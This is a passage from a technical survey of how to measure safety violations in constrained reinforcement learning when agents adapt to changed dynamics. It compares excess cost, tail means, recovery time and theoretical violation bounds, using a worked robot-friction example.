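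A subtler problem is that the CMDP constraint applies to expected cost, not to each episode, as Vignola and colleagues stress. Suppose a policy has a cost of either 15 or 35 in each episode, with equal probability. Its expected cost is 25, so it satisfies the constraint. But its excess cost will average 5 per episode, or 50 over ten episodes, which is more than four times B's. Averaging several episodes before subtracting the budget removes most of this effect, but it would also hide C's bad episode.

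On a real machine, it makes more sense to calculate the excess separately for each episode, because high-cost episodes do damage whatever the policy's expected cost is. But the evaluator should not present the result as a test of the CMDP constraint. They should also calculate the excess within each adaptation run before averaging over runs. Otherwise, if one robot has a cost of 0 in its third episode and another has a cost of 50, the average of 25 hides the second robot's violation.

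Neither calculation lets an episode under the budget offset one over it. Some theoretical papers, including *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), allow this by adding up signed violations, while others, such as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), add only the amounts over budget.

Excess cost is therefore a good choice if the budget marks a real threshold of harm, or if oscillation is the main worry. Otherwise, total cost over a common number of steps is safer as the main figure because it depends on fewer assumptions. An evaluator with a complete log can easily report both. A disagreement between them, like the one over B, means that one method takes many unsafe steps but keeps them within the budget.

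### The slope of the violation curve

Sometimes early violations are unavoidable, and the evaluator mainly wants to know whether the agent is learning from them. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) studied such a case in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated racing car. Every step on which a wheel skidded had a cost of 1, and the budget was zero, so any agent that explored would violate the constraint at first. Their method, CAP, plans with a learned model of the environment and adds a penalty to predicted costs where the model is uncertain. To compare versions of CAP, they plotted the running total of episodes that violated the constraint and looked at the slope, since a flatter curve means the agent is adding fewer new violations.

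The slope over a whole run is the violation frequency. The slope near the end of the run is the violation frequency after adaptation, so, like final cost, it doesn't reflect what happened during adaptation. In the friction example, no method goes over the budget after episode 5, so all three curves level off. They do so at different heights (3, 5 and 1), but the late slope is zero for all of them. If the evaluator plots cumulative cost instead of counting episodes over budget, the slopes at the end are 8, 24 and 12, which are the final costs.

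A curve can also be flat because the agent has not learned the task. A Lagrangian method that Ma and colleagues used for comparison violated the constraint in about 101 of its first 200 racing episodes. After 1,000 episodes the count was still about 101, so the slope had dropped to zero. But its return was −3.2, lower than the 3.9 for taking random actions, so the car had learned to avoid skidding without learning to race. Another method, FOCOPS, had learned to drive, but its violations rose from 172 to 581 over the same 800 episodes, or about one in every two episodes. Ma and colleagues therefore restricted their claim about slopes to versions of CAP that had learned some non-trivial driving.

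Girstl and colleagues build this check into a more recent variant. They count the episodes in which the agent reaches its goal and, separately, those in which it does so without violating a constraint. The slopes of the two curves, smoothed over 20,000 steps, show how often the agent succeeds and how often it succeeds safely. An agent that stays still scores zero on both. They argue that these counts remain comparable when the environment changes, whereas the reward may change simply because the safe route has become longer. The drawback, as with violation frequency, is that an episode with one unsafe step counts as a single failure, the same as an episode with ninety.

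For an adaptation study, it is best to publish the whole cumulative curve so that readers can see how much harm had built up by any given episode and how fast it was still growing.

### The break-even horizon

A starts badly and ends well, so its position on total cost depends on when the evaluator stops counting. The following table extends the friction example beyond the tenth episode, assuming that each method keeps its final cost:

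| Episodes counted | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Total cost of C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 215 | 136 | 118 |
| 10 | 255 | 256 | 178 |
| 20 | 335 | 496 | 298 |
| 30 | 415 | 736 | 418 |
| 60 | 655 | 1,456 | 778 |

A has by far the highest total after five episodes but the lowest after sixty. A and B appear nearly tied only because the original table stopped at ten episodes. After nine, A's total was still 15 higher than B's.

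The point at which A overtakes C is easy to calculate. After ten episodes, A's total is 255 and rises by 8 per episode, while C's is 178 and rises by 12. After n more episodes, A has the lower total if

> 255 + 8n < 178 + 12n

which means that n must be greater than 77/4, or 19.25. A's total therefore first falls below C's at episode 30, when it is 415 against 418. More generally, the number of extra episodes needed is the gap in total cost so far divided by the gap in final cost per episode.

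That second gap is often small, so the break-even point can move a lot. If A's cost settles at 10 instead of 8, the break-even point moves from episode 30 to episode 49. If it settles at 12, A never catches up. On the other hand, C's bad episode may recur. If C has an episode with a cost of 70 in every block of ten, A overtakes it at episode 15. Separate test episodes after adaptation can reduce this uncertainty, but the evaluator should still give a range for the break-even point.

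Excess cost has no such crossover in this example. All three methods stay within the budget after episode 5, so their excess costs remain at 110, 11 and 45. A can never make up for its first three episodes, under the assumption that going further below the budget has no value. The CRAX version still needs a stated horizon because it divides by the length of the run. Over a hundred episodes, A's cumulative violation is 0.044, the same as B's over ten.

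Adding up cost over a short period can also make a method look safer than it is, because the agent may not have learned enough to be dangerous. Ma and colleagues trained agents to make a simulated runner go as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. After 100 episodes, the methods they compared with CAP had no violations, while CAP averaged 1.7. The other methods were safe only because they hadn't yet learned to run. By 1,000 episodes, they had violated the limit in between 108 and 378 episodes. Ma and colleagues stopped CAP after 100 episodes, so these figures don't compare the methods over equal experience. But if CAP had continued at the same rate, it would have had about 17 violations by 1,000 episodes, and the ranking would have reversed.

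This effect may be weaker for agents that adapt after a dynamics shift, because they usually already know how to do the task. It could still appear if the shift leaves the agent unable to move properly. A runner that has just lost a leg may stay under a speed limit only because it can't run fast enough to break it, then start to break it as it recovers.

An evaluator can use the same arithmetic to choose a method for a given interval between shifts. If the robot has to adapt to a new floor every ten episodes, A's total over three floors is 765 and C's is 534. If each floor lasts sixty episodes, A's total per floor is 655 and C's is 778. When the intervals vary but are never shorter than ten episodes, the evaluator only needs the average interval, because each extra episode adds a fixed amount to the total. A then has the lower expected cost if the average is above 29.25 episodes.

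A cumulative figure is therefore incomplete without the number of episodes or steps it covers, and that number should reflect the expected time between shifts in deployment. Maintenance records may provide a rough estimate for a factory robot. If no estimate is available, the evaluator can report the break-even point. Readers can then see that A has a lower total cost than C when conditions last at least 30 episodes and apply this to their own robots, which the totals of 255 and 178 wouldn't let them do.

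## Reporting the worst episode and the timing of violations

Over ten episodes, method A takes 255 unsafe steps and method B takes 256. A takes 90 of them in episode 1, while B never takes more than 28 in one episode. If every unsafe step is a separate scrape that costs the same to repair, the total is enough to compare the methods. But harm often grows faster than the number of unsafe steps. If a robot breaks once it takes 80 unsafe steps in an episode, A breaks it in episode 1 and B doesn't break it in any of the ten episodes.

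We can represent this roughly by squaring each episode's cost before adding them up. A then scores 13,745 and B 6,584, so by this measure A does about twice as much harm as B with almost the same total cost. C scores 6,196, close to B, despite a much lower total cost. Squaring is arbitrary, and an evaluator rarely knows the true relationship between cost and harm. Reporting the worst episodes next to the total lets readers apply their own weighting.

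Reporting the worst episode only works if the cost reflects severity. When each unsafe step adds 1, the worst episode is the one with the most unsafe steps, which may not be the one with the hardest collision. A single crash at full speed could add only 1, the same as a light scrape. If the robot can measure impact force, the cost should include it.

### Worst-episode cost and tail mean

Worst-episode cost is the highest cost of any single episode in an adaptation run. The tail mean, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average cost of a stated worst share of episodes. If C₍₁₎ is the highest episode cost, C₍₂₎ the next highest and so on, then for a share α of K episodes

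> tail mean = (C₍₁₎ + C₍₂₎ + … + C₍ₘ₎) / m,  where m = α × K

as long as m is a whole number. The worst 20% of a ten-episode run is two episodes. The table also includes two measures of timing.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst-episode cost | 90 | 28 | 70 |
| Tail mean (worst two episodes) | 75 | 28 | 41 |
| Longest recovery time, in episodes | 3 | 5 | 1 |
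| Last episode over budget | 3 | 5 | 4 |

B's bad episodes are by far the mildest, but B takes the longest to get back within the budget. A and C have similar worst episodes, but A's tail mean is much higher because its second-worst episode had a cost of 60, compared with 12 for C's.

Worst-episode cost is the better measure if one bad episode can end the deployment. But it depends on a single episode, so it can change a lot when someone repeats the experiment. The tail mean is steadier, but the evaluator has to choose a share of episodes that suits how rare the failures are. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares agents with similar returns in a game where they should avoid killing. One agent has a budget of one violation in each episode, and a Lagrangian agent has to meet its budget only on average. Over the worst 10%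 of episodes, the tail mean is 1.04 violations for the agent with the per-episode budget and 1.14 for the Lagrangian agent. These values are close because most of those episodes have exactly one violation, even though the Lagrangian agent went over one violation in 1.3% of all its episodes and the other agent in 0.4%. With the worst 1%, the tail means would be about 1.4 for the agent with the per-episode budget and at least 2 for the Lagrangian agent.

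Worst-episode cost also tends to rise with the number of episodes, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose each episode has a 5% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs 12. In ten episodes, the agent has a 40% chance of at least one bad episode, and its worst-episode cost averages 47. In a hundred episodes, a bad one is almost certain, and the average is above 99. The agent would look half as safe only because it was evaluated over more episodes.

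The tail mean can move in the opposite direction. If A continues at a cost of 8 per episode until it has run a hundred episodes, its worst 20% grows from two episodes to twenty, and its tail mean falls from 75 to 16.75. This is well within the budget, although the episode with a cost of 90 still happened. Either comparison therefore requires the same horizon for all methods. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, likewise ask researchers to state the length of their training runs and keep it constant across the experiments they compare.

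### Finding the worst episode before averaging over runs

Researchers usually repeat an adaptation with several independently trained agents and plot the average cost in each episode. The peak of this curve can be far below the cost of the individual agents' worst episodes.

Suppose two runs have a cost of 2 in every episode, except that one spikes to 100 in episode 3 and the other spikes to 100 in episode 7. The averaged curve has two peaks of 51, while the average worst-episode cost is 100. With ten runs that each spike in a different one of ten episodes, the averaged curve is flat at 11.8. This is less than half the budget of 25, although every run had an episode at four times the budget.

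The peak of the average is never higher than the average of the peaks, and the two are equal only if all the runs peak in the same episode. This may well happen after an abrupt shift, because an agent like A is at its worst in episode 1 in every run. The gap is larger for methods like C, whose bad episode could come at any point. The evaluator should therefore find each run's peak first and then average the peaks, just as excess cost is calculated within each run before averaging. The highest value from any run is also worth reporting, provided every method had the same number of runs.

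Kwon and colleagues' per-episode budget has the same problem because it limits expected cost. If each robot in the ten-run example is equally likely to spike in any of the ten episodes, the expected cost of every episode is 11.8, and the agent meets the requirement. Smoothing over time can also flatten a spike, so a reported peak needs a stated window. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, for example, measures its highest violation rate over 1,000 steps.

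Chan and colleagues made a similar distinction for reward. They measured risk across runs by averaging the final performance of the worst runs. Within a run, they measured the largest drops from one evaluation to the next, and drawdown, which is how far performance has fallen below its best level so far. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these metrics and also averages the worst results from repeated tests of finished policies.

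Drawdown is also useful for cost if the evaluator measures how far the cost has risen above its lowest level so far. C's cost rises by 58 in episode 4. A's cost only falls after the shift, so its measured rise would be zero, which is misleading because A has the worst episode. Including the last episode before the friction change fixes this. If A's cost was 10 in that episode, its rise is 80.

### The tails of trained policies

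To measure how much the usual average misses after training, Tetteh and Fleming ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes, with exploration switched off, and averaged the ten highest costs to get a tail mean. They called a policy tail-safe if its tail mean was within the budget of 25. They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, in nine combinations of algorithm and task with one to four training runs each. None was tail-safe, and the tail means ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

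In eight of the nine combinations, however, the average cost was between 47 and 87, so an evaluator could have rejected those policies without looking at the tail. The exception was an older algorithm, CPO, on one task, where its average cost was 19 and its tail mean was 139.

The study's later experiments provide a clearer example. On a pushing task, Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, had an average cost of 20 and a tail mean of 204. Ten episodes that average 204 add 20.4 to the average over a hundred, so they account for practically all of the cost, and the robot was almost perfectly safe in the other ninety.

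Tetteh and Fleming then looked at whether training could bring the tail within the budget without the agent giving up on its task. For navigation among many hazards, they drew on 38 archived training runs that used four kinds of stricter constraint, some of which raised the penalty in response to the agent's highest-cost recent episodes. On the task they tested most thoroughly, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero as the agents stopped doing anything useful, but the agents still had very unsafe episodes, and the tail mean stayed above about 130.

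Tails were much easier to control on four tasks in which simulated robots had to run or hop without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of these tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. Versions of OQ-SAC with one component removed were also tail-safe on the two tasks where the researchers tried them. Standard Lagrangian methods were also sometimes tail-safe when trained with a stricter budget of 5 or 10, but the researchers did only one training run per setting.

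Their explanation is that a tail is controllable when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. On one running task, every test episode was within the budget and the typical return was high. On a navigation task with buttons, at most 7% of episodes were both safe and successful. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks with controllable tails all involved running or hopping and the others all involved navigation, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

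The researchers also varied the number of hazards on one navigation task, using a single training run for each number. The tail mean was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. With two hazards it was 116, higher than with four, even though the policy stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 episodes. Its six unsafe episodes must therefore have averaged at least 177. Judged only by its violation frequency of 6%, this policy would have looked fairly safe.

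All of these figures come from policies that had finished training, so they don't estimate costs during adaptation. When a fixed policy runs a hundred times, its worst ten episodes mostly result from bad luck or difficult layouts, whereas an adapting agent's worst episodes also include mistakes it has not yet learned to avoid. A's worst two episodes, for example, are its first two. The study is still relevant to adaptation because averages can hide rare, high-cost episodes in either setting.

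Its test is also useful after an adaptation run, for example to check whether C's bad episode recurs. If one episode in ten still has a cost of 70 and the rest have a cost of 12, the average is 17.8, which is within the budget, but the tail mean for the worst 10% of episodes is 70.

### Recovery time

Recovery time is the number of episodes or steps from the start of a violation until the agent is back within its budget. In the friction example, A goes over the budget in episode 1 and is back under it in episode 4, so its recovery time is 3. A short recovery time is valuable if someone can supervise the robot for a while after each shift, or if damage builds up until the robot gets a rest.

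The last violating episode shows how long the supervisor has to stay. C recovers from its only violation in one episode, but a supervisor who left after its three safe episodes at the start would have missed that violation. This measure treats all violations alike, so one episode with a cost of 26 near the end of a long run can make a good method look slow.

Averaging recovery times can also mislead. An agent that goes over the budget in every other episode recovers in one episode each time, so its average is the same as C's, even though it has five violations in ten episodes. If a violation continues past the end of the window, its recovery time is unknown. The evaluator should report it as "more than" the time observed, because dropping it would reward a method for never recovering.

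Belouadah and colleagues made recovery a central part of their evaluation of CSPO, a Lagrangian method that adds an extra penalty while a violation lasts. This penalty is stronger when changes to the policy have little effect on cost, and weaker when a small change could overshoot.

They trained agents on nine simulated tasks for 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. They measured "time to safety", the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost was back within the budget. CSPO recovered faster than all five other methods on six tasks, and APPO was fastest on the other three. On PointGoal, a navigation task, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average and a standard Lagrangian method took 7.1. Even 3.1 epochs is about 62 episodes of 1,000 steps, which is a long recovery for a real robot.

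The paper also lists the number of violations, which appears to mean the number of epochs over the budget. One method has 214.5 violations on PointGoal with an average recovery of 21.5 epochs, and that many separate violations could not fit into 500 epochs. On this reading, CSPO spent 66 epochs over the budget on PointGoal, compared with 112 for the standard Lagrangian method. Dividing these totals by the average recovery times gives about 21 separate violations per run for CSPO and 16 for the standard method. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over several runs, but they suggest that CSPO reduced its time over the budget by ending violations faster rather than by having fewer of them.

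A method can recover quickly and still violate often. In a task to control a simulated humanoid, APPO had the shortest average recovery, at 4.2 epochs, but was over the budget for 135 epochs. CUP took 6.3 epochs to recover but was over the budget for only 36. Most evaluators would prefer CUP, so they should report a count of violations alongside recovery time.

Belouadah and colleagues exclude the first 30% of training, or 150 epochs, from violation frequency, but they don't say whether they also exclude it from the violation counts. Excluding the start has some justification when agents learn from scratch, because early violations may reflect the random starting policy more than the training method. In the friction example, however, the first 30% is three episodes, which contain all of A's violations. A's violation frequency would drop from 0.3 to 0, while B's would be 2/7 and C's 1/7, even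 though A had the episode with the highest cost.

### Unbroken runs of unsafe steps

Timing within an episode can matter as well. A robot arm that touches someone for 90 consecutive steps may cause an injury that 90 brief contacts would not. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of this called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. The calculation starts with the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and divides it by the length of the episode. It then takes the highest result in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, and averages over batches:

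> EMCC = average over batches of max (longest unsafe run / episode length)

Because the agent changes as it learns, Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC separately for each third of training. They also used a version that averages only the highest values within each third.

The experiments covered five algorithms, with three training runs each, on three existing tasks and a simple new one with four levels. In the new task, the agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden. Episodes last 50 steps. At the hardest level, CPO and another algorithm, WCSAC, had the same cost rate over training, 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. These values correspond to unbroken runs of about 10 and 25 unsafe steps, a difference the cost rate does not show.

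The comparison is a little unfair to CPO because its batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's contained one, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. CPO still had the lower EMCC, so this result is probably sound. When a method with single-episode batches has the lower EMCC, the batch size could be part of the reason.

A low EMCC alone is also weak evidence of safety. At the same level, a Lagrangian method called TRPO-Lag had an even lower EMCC of 0.19 in the last third of training. According to Eckel and colleagues, it had learned to ignore the forbidden region and go straight through it. Each crossing was short, but the final policy had a cost of 9 per episode against a budget of 5, while WCSAC's final policy had a cost of almost zero.

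Dividing by episode length helps expose agents whose episodes have a low cost only because they end early. On a hopping task, TRPO-Lag had lower episode costs than another method in the first third of training, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher. In adaptation studies, though, the division can make a short violation score worse than a long one. An agent that is unsafe for 5 steps and falls over on the sixth scores 0.83, while one that is unsafe for 400 consecutive steps out of 1,000 scores 0.4. If harm depends on how long the contact lasts, the raw number of steps is more informative. It is also easy to convert into time. At 20 steps per second, 90 consecutive unsafe steps last 4.5 seconds.

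Episode costs don't show the longest unsafe run, so the log needs an extra column for it. The code should keep a counter that goes up by one on each unsafe step and returns to zero on each safe one, and record the counter's highest value when the episode ends. How bad a high value is depends on what the cost represents. For collisions, the episode's total cost is the better guide, because ninety separate collisions would usually be worse than one long, gentle contact.

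## Checking which violations a theoretical guarantee counts

An evaluator calculates all the measures so far from a log, after the violations have happened. Theorists try to prove in advance that an algorithm's total violation will stay below some bound. Such a proof can be a good reason to choose a method for a real robot, depending on what the bound includes. Some bounds let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, and nearly all limit expected cost rather than the cost the robot actually incurs.

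The proofs usually cover two totals, each summed over K episodes. Regret is the reward the agent loses while it learns, calculated for each episode as the expected reward of the best policy that meets the constraint minus that of the policy the agent used. Cumulative constraint violation adds up the expected cost of the agent's policy minus the budget. A total is sublinear if it grows more slowly than K, so that the average per episode approaches zero.

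### Signed and positive-part violation

Let Jₖ be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. A theorist can add up the violations in two ways:

> signed violation = Σ (Jₖ − d)
>
> positive-part violation = Σ max(Jₖ − d, 0)

An episode under the budget lowers the signed violation but leaves the positive-part violation unchanged. The positive-part version is the theoretical counterpart of excess cost. A log contains realised costs instead of expected ones, but the friction example still shows how far apart the two sums can be:

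| Measure | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signed violation | 5 | 6 | −72 |
| Positive-part violation | 110 | 11 | 45 |

C's episode with a cost of 70 adds 45 to its signed violation, but each of its nine safe episodes subtracts 13, which leaves a total of −72. An eleventh episode with 97 unsafe steps would only raise that total to zero. A and B have the same signed violation, although A's positive-part violation is ten times B's. One more episode at a cost of 8 would lower A's signed violation to −12.

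The signed sum is still meaningful. It equals total cost minus K times the budget, so it ranks methods exactly as total cost does when they run for the same number of episodes. However, a signed sum of zero does not imply that every episode was safe.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) drew this distinction in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. They could bound the positive-part violation for algorithms based on linear programming, but only the signed violation for Lagrangian algorithms.

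In the linear programming approach, the agent keeps a set of models that fit its data. Before each episode, it looks at the policies that appear to meet the constraint and picks the one that does best under the most favourable of these models. Because this choice is optimistic, the policy may exceed the budget, but by no more than the model's error, which shrinks as the agent collects data. Each episode's violation therefore has its own limit, and the theorist can add up these limits without letting episodes under budget offset episodes over it.

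For Lagrangian methods, the proof relies on their adjustable weight on cost. Each update adds the step size times (cost − d) to the weight, or more if the weight would otherwise fall below zero. If the weight starts at zero, adding up the updates gives

> signed violation ≤ final weight / step size

A theorist who can show that the weight stays small can therefore bound the signed violation with little extra work. But the cost can still swing above and below the budget, and Stooke and colleagues set out to reduce this oscillation. Efroni and colleagues left open whether Lagrangian algorithms could have stronger guarantees, although they suspected that the difference was not just a weakness of their proofs. The question matters because many practical methods are Lagrangian.

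Regret can hide poor performance in the same way. An agent that violates the constraint may earn more reward than the best safe policy, which makes its regret for that episode negative and offsets positive regret from other episodes. Efroni and colleagues therefore also defined a version of regret that counts only the episodes where it is positive.

### Algorithms that allow no violation

A positive-part bound still permits some unsafe episodes. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that this makes the bound unsuitable where a single violation could be disastrous. Their algorithm, DOPE+, belongs to a line of work that aims to keep the expected cost within the budget in every episode, with high probability.

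These algorithms use pessimistic cost estimates instead of optimistic ones. DOPE+ adds two margins to its cost estimate, one for errors in the measured costs and one for errors in the model of the dynamics. If a policy's estimated cost is within the budget with both margins included, its true cost almost certainly is too. An agent with little data needs large margins, so it may be unable to show that any new policy is safe.

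Yu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent starts with a baseline policy and knows its expected cost, which is strictly below the budget. Their regret bound is inversely proportional to the gap between that cost and the budget. With a budget of 25, the bound is twenty times as high for a baseline with an expected cost of 24 as for one with an expected cost of 5.

This assumption is hard to meet after a dynamics shift. Suppose A's policy had a safety cost of 10 per episode on the old floor, and the designer chose it as the baseline. On the new floor, its safety cost is 90, so the proof no longer applies, and the agent would begin with a serious violation while following a policy assumed to be safe. The designer would instead need a policy known to be safe on the new floor before the robot had driven on it, such as one that moves very slowly.

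Vignola and colleagues make an assumption that fits this situation better. The designer supplies an initial model and a limit on how wrong it can be. At least one policy must then stay below the budget, by some margin, under all the dynamics this limit allows. To prepare for a change in friction, the designer could widen the limit until it includes slippery floors. But a wider limit makes it harder to find a policy that is safe under all the allowed dynamics, and the guarantee fails if the floor is more slippery than the limit allows.

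Even when the assumptions hold, "no violation" refers to expected cost, so a single episode can still go far over the budget.

### What a square-root bound allows in a short adaptation

Many bounds grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Suppose that a theorem limits an algorithm's positive-part violation to 50√K:

| Episodes (K) | Violation allowed | Average per episode |
|---:|---:|---:|
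| 10 | 158 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 500 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |

Total violation keeps rising even as the average per episode falls. An agent that runs for 10,000 episodes may accumulate ten times as much violation as one that runs for 100. Over ten episodes, the bound is so loose that A, B and C would all satisfy it, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

The bound also doesn't require violations to be spread evenly over the run. An episode of 1,000 steps can exceed a budget of 25 by up to 975, so an agent could use up the allowance for 10,000 episodes in the first six and never violate the constraint again. Theorems that also apply to every shorter stretch of the run don't always prevent this. In those of Efroni and colleagues, the bound for a shorter stretch still contains the full K, so the limit for the first ten episodes of a long run is the same as for the whole run.

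The bound allows more violations when the floor changes repeatedly. If the floor changes every 100 episodes and the agent has to relearn each time, the bound allows 500 violations per floor. Over 10,000 episodes, that is 50,000 violations, and the average stays at 5 per episode instead of falling to 0.5.

A constant of 50 is also very generous to the theory. The main term in Efroni and colleagues' bound for their first linear programming algorithm is

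> H² × √(S × N × K)

where H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states, and N is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. For a small problem with 100 states, four possible next states and 1,000 steps per episode, this equals 20 million times √K. Yet no agent can incur a cost above 1,000 in an episode of that length. The main term only drops below this obvious limit after 400 million episodes, even without the constants, logarithms and additional term that the full bound includes.

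For a ten-episode adaptation, the bound provides practically no evidence of safety, so the evaluator has to rely on the log. The algorithm may still perform well, because the bound has to cover the hardest problem of a given size, and a typical problem may be much easier.

### Four kinds of guarantee for adapting agents

Some theorists have studied adaptation directly, either by letting the environment change or through meta-learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks so it can adapt quickly to a new one. A task might be controlling a robot on one particular floor. Their results include four kinds of guarantee, all of which limit expected rather than realised cost.

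| Guarantee | What it limits | Can one bad task be averaged away? | Can one bad episode be averaged away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks | Average signed violation of the adapted policies | Yes | Yes, and episodes during adaptation don't count |
| Changing conditions | Total signed violation over all episodes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety at every update | Expected cost of each updated policy on each task | No | Only if the policy's other possible episodes are safe enough |
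| Safe exploration at test time | Expected cost of each policy used on the test task | No, but the guarantee may fail on rare tasks | Only if the policy's other possible episodes are safe enough |

### Averages over tasks

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that arrive one after another. An existing safe learning algorithm adapts to each task for a fixed number of steps. A second algorithm then uses the result to choose a better starting policy and learning rate for the next task. For n tasks, the measure of safety is

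> task-averaged violation = (1/n) × Σ (expected cost of the adapted policy − budget)

If the adapted policies have constraint costs of 10, 10, 10 and 70 on four floors, the average is 25. With a budget of 25, the task-averaged violation is zero, although the robot exceeds the budget by 45 on the fourth floor.

The formula also uses only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end of each adaptation, so it is a theoretical version of final cost. A, B and C, with final costs of 8, 24 and 12, would all have a negative violation on this task, however many unsafe steps they took earlier. The expectation also averages over randomness in the learning algorithm, so it can hide a bad adaptation run even within a single task.

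What the theory does show is how experience with similar tasks can help. In the simplest version of the result, the bound is proportional to

> √(log n / n + D²) / √M

where M is the number of learning steps per task and D² measures how far the best policies for the tasks are, on average, from a common starting policy. As the number of tasks grows, the first term under the root disappears and the bound depends only on D and M. It reaches zero if the tasks all have the same best policy. This version assumes that the agent learns the best policy for each task afterwards, and Khattar and colleagues also prove a more practical version that uses estimates.

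The limit on the violation in a single task increases with the distance between that task's best policy and the starting policy, so the guarantee is weakest on the floor that differs most from the others. That floor also has little effect on the average if there are many ordinary floors. An evaluator using such a result should therefore report the worst task alongside the average, and record the costs during adaptation separately.

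### Conditions that change over time

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) lets the rewards, constraints and dynamics change between episodes. Its Lagrangian algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals so that old data does not bias them. The guarantee covers every episode, including those just after a change, so it is more relevant to adaptation than a bound on the returned policy.

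However, Ding and Lavaei add up the signed violations before replacing a negative total with zero. In the friction example, this gives 5 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. They justify the choice with applications such as supply chains and energy systems, where the aim is to balance supply and demand in the long run. That makes sense if a surplus can make up for an earlier shortage, but safe driving by a robot doesn't make up for an earlier collision.

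They also acknowledge that the agent may not be able to meet the constraint in every episode, because it does not know in advance how conditions will change. In most of the cases they study, their bounds grow with K^(2/3) or K^(3/4), which is faster than the square root of K. The bounds also grow with the cube root of the total amount of change.

If the floor changes a fixed number of times, the total amount of change stays constant, and the average violation approaches zero in a long enough run. But if the floor changes every hundred episodes, the total change grows in proportion to K. Even the slower-growing bound then becomes proportional to

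> K^(2/3) × K^(1/3) = K

so there is no longer any guarantee that the average will fall. A designer who expects regular shifts gets much less from the theorem than one who expects a few shifts and then a long stable period.

The algorithm must also know in advance a limit on the total change. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, call this undesirable in practice. They focus on cases where the limit is unknown and aim for sublinear regret and zero constraint violation. The evaluator should check whether any claim of zero violation applies to each episode or to a signed total, because C also has zero violation by the signed total.

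*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) discusses bandits, which are simpler problems where each decision stands alone. It cites a proof that no algorithm can always keep both regret and violation sublinear when the constraints can change arbitrarily from round to round. Researchers often respond by comparing the agent with only a fraction of the best possible reward and by letting safe rounds cancel out violations. The paper also describes an earlier method that bounds positive-part violation, but the bound includes a term for how much the losses and constraints change.

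*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives its algorithm a sublinear bound on positive-part violation when the constraints vary randomly around a fixed average, but only on the signed sum when they can change arbitrarily. A reader who sees the stronger guarantee in the abstract or introduction could easily assume that it also covers a robot whose constraints keep changing.

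### Safety at every update

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, require the policy to be safe after every update, which they call anytime safety. During training, they look for a starting policy that meets the constraint on every task in the training distribution. On a new task, the agent repeatedly updates this policy, making actions more likely if they increase expected reward and less likely if they increase expected cost. Xu and Zhu derive a formula for each updated policy, so the agent does not have to find it through many small changes.

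The proof shows that if the current policy is safe and certain parameters are set correctly, the updated policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. Since the starting policy is safe, every later policy is also safe by induction. The guarantee applies to each task separately, so safe behavior on one task can't offset violations on another.

The theorem also lets the designer relax the constraint on the starting policy. With no relaxation, the adapted policy is strictly safe, but the theorem compares its reward with that of a policy more cautious than the true optimum. With the largest relaxation, the comparison is with the true optimum, but the adapted policy may exceed the budget by up to an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount factor, which determines how much weight later steps get. At a typical γ of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. An evaluator should therefore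 check how much relaxation the experiments used before describing the method as safe at every step.

At each adaptation step, Xu and Zhu plot the highest cost on any of the test tasks. This suits the guarantee, since a single bad task would show up. Their reward plots show the average over tasks.

A more serious limitation is that the safety proof assumes the agent knows the test task, as Ni and Kamgarpour point out. After an unexpected change in friction, the agent has to estimate the effect of each action from experience, and a wrong estimate could make an update unsafe.

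*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres et al., 2025) shows that this kind of guarantee becomes probabilistic when the agent works from estimates. If the agent collects enough episodes before each update, a safe policy leads to another safe policy with at least a chosen probability. That probability needs to be very high if there are many updates. With a 99% chance of safety at each update and independent failures, the chance that 100 updates are all safe is about 37%. The episodes needed for the estimates are also part of the adaptation period, and a robot that moves to a new floor after ten episodes may not have time to collect them.

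### Safe exploration at test time

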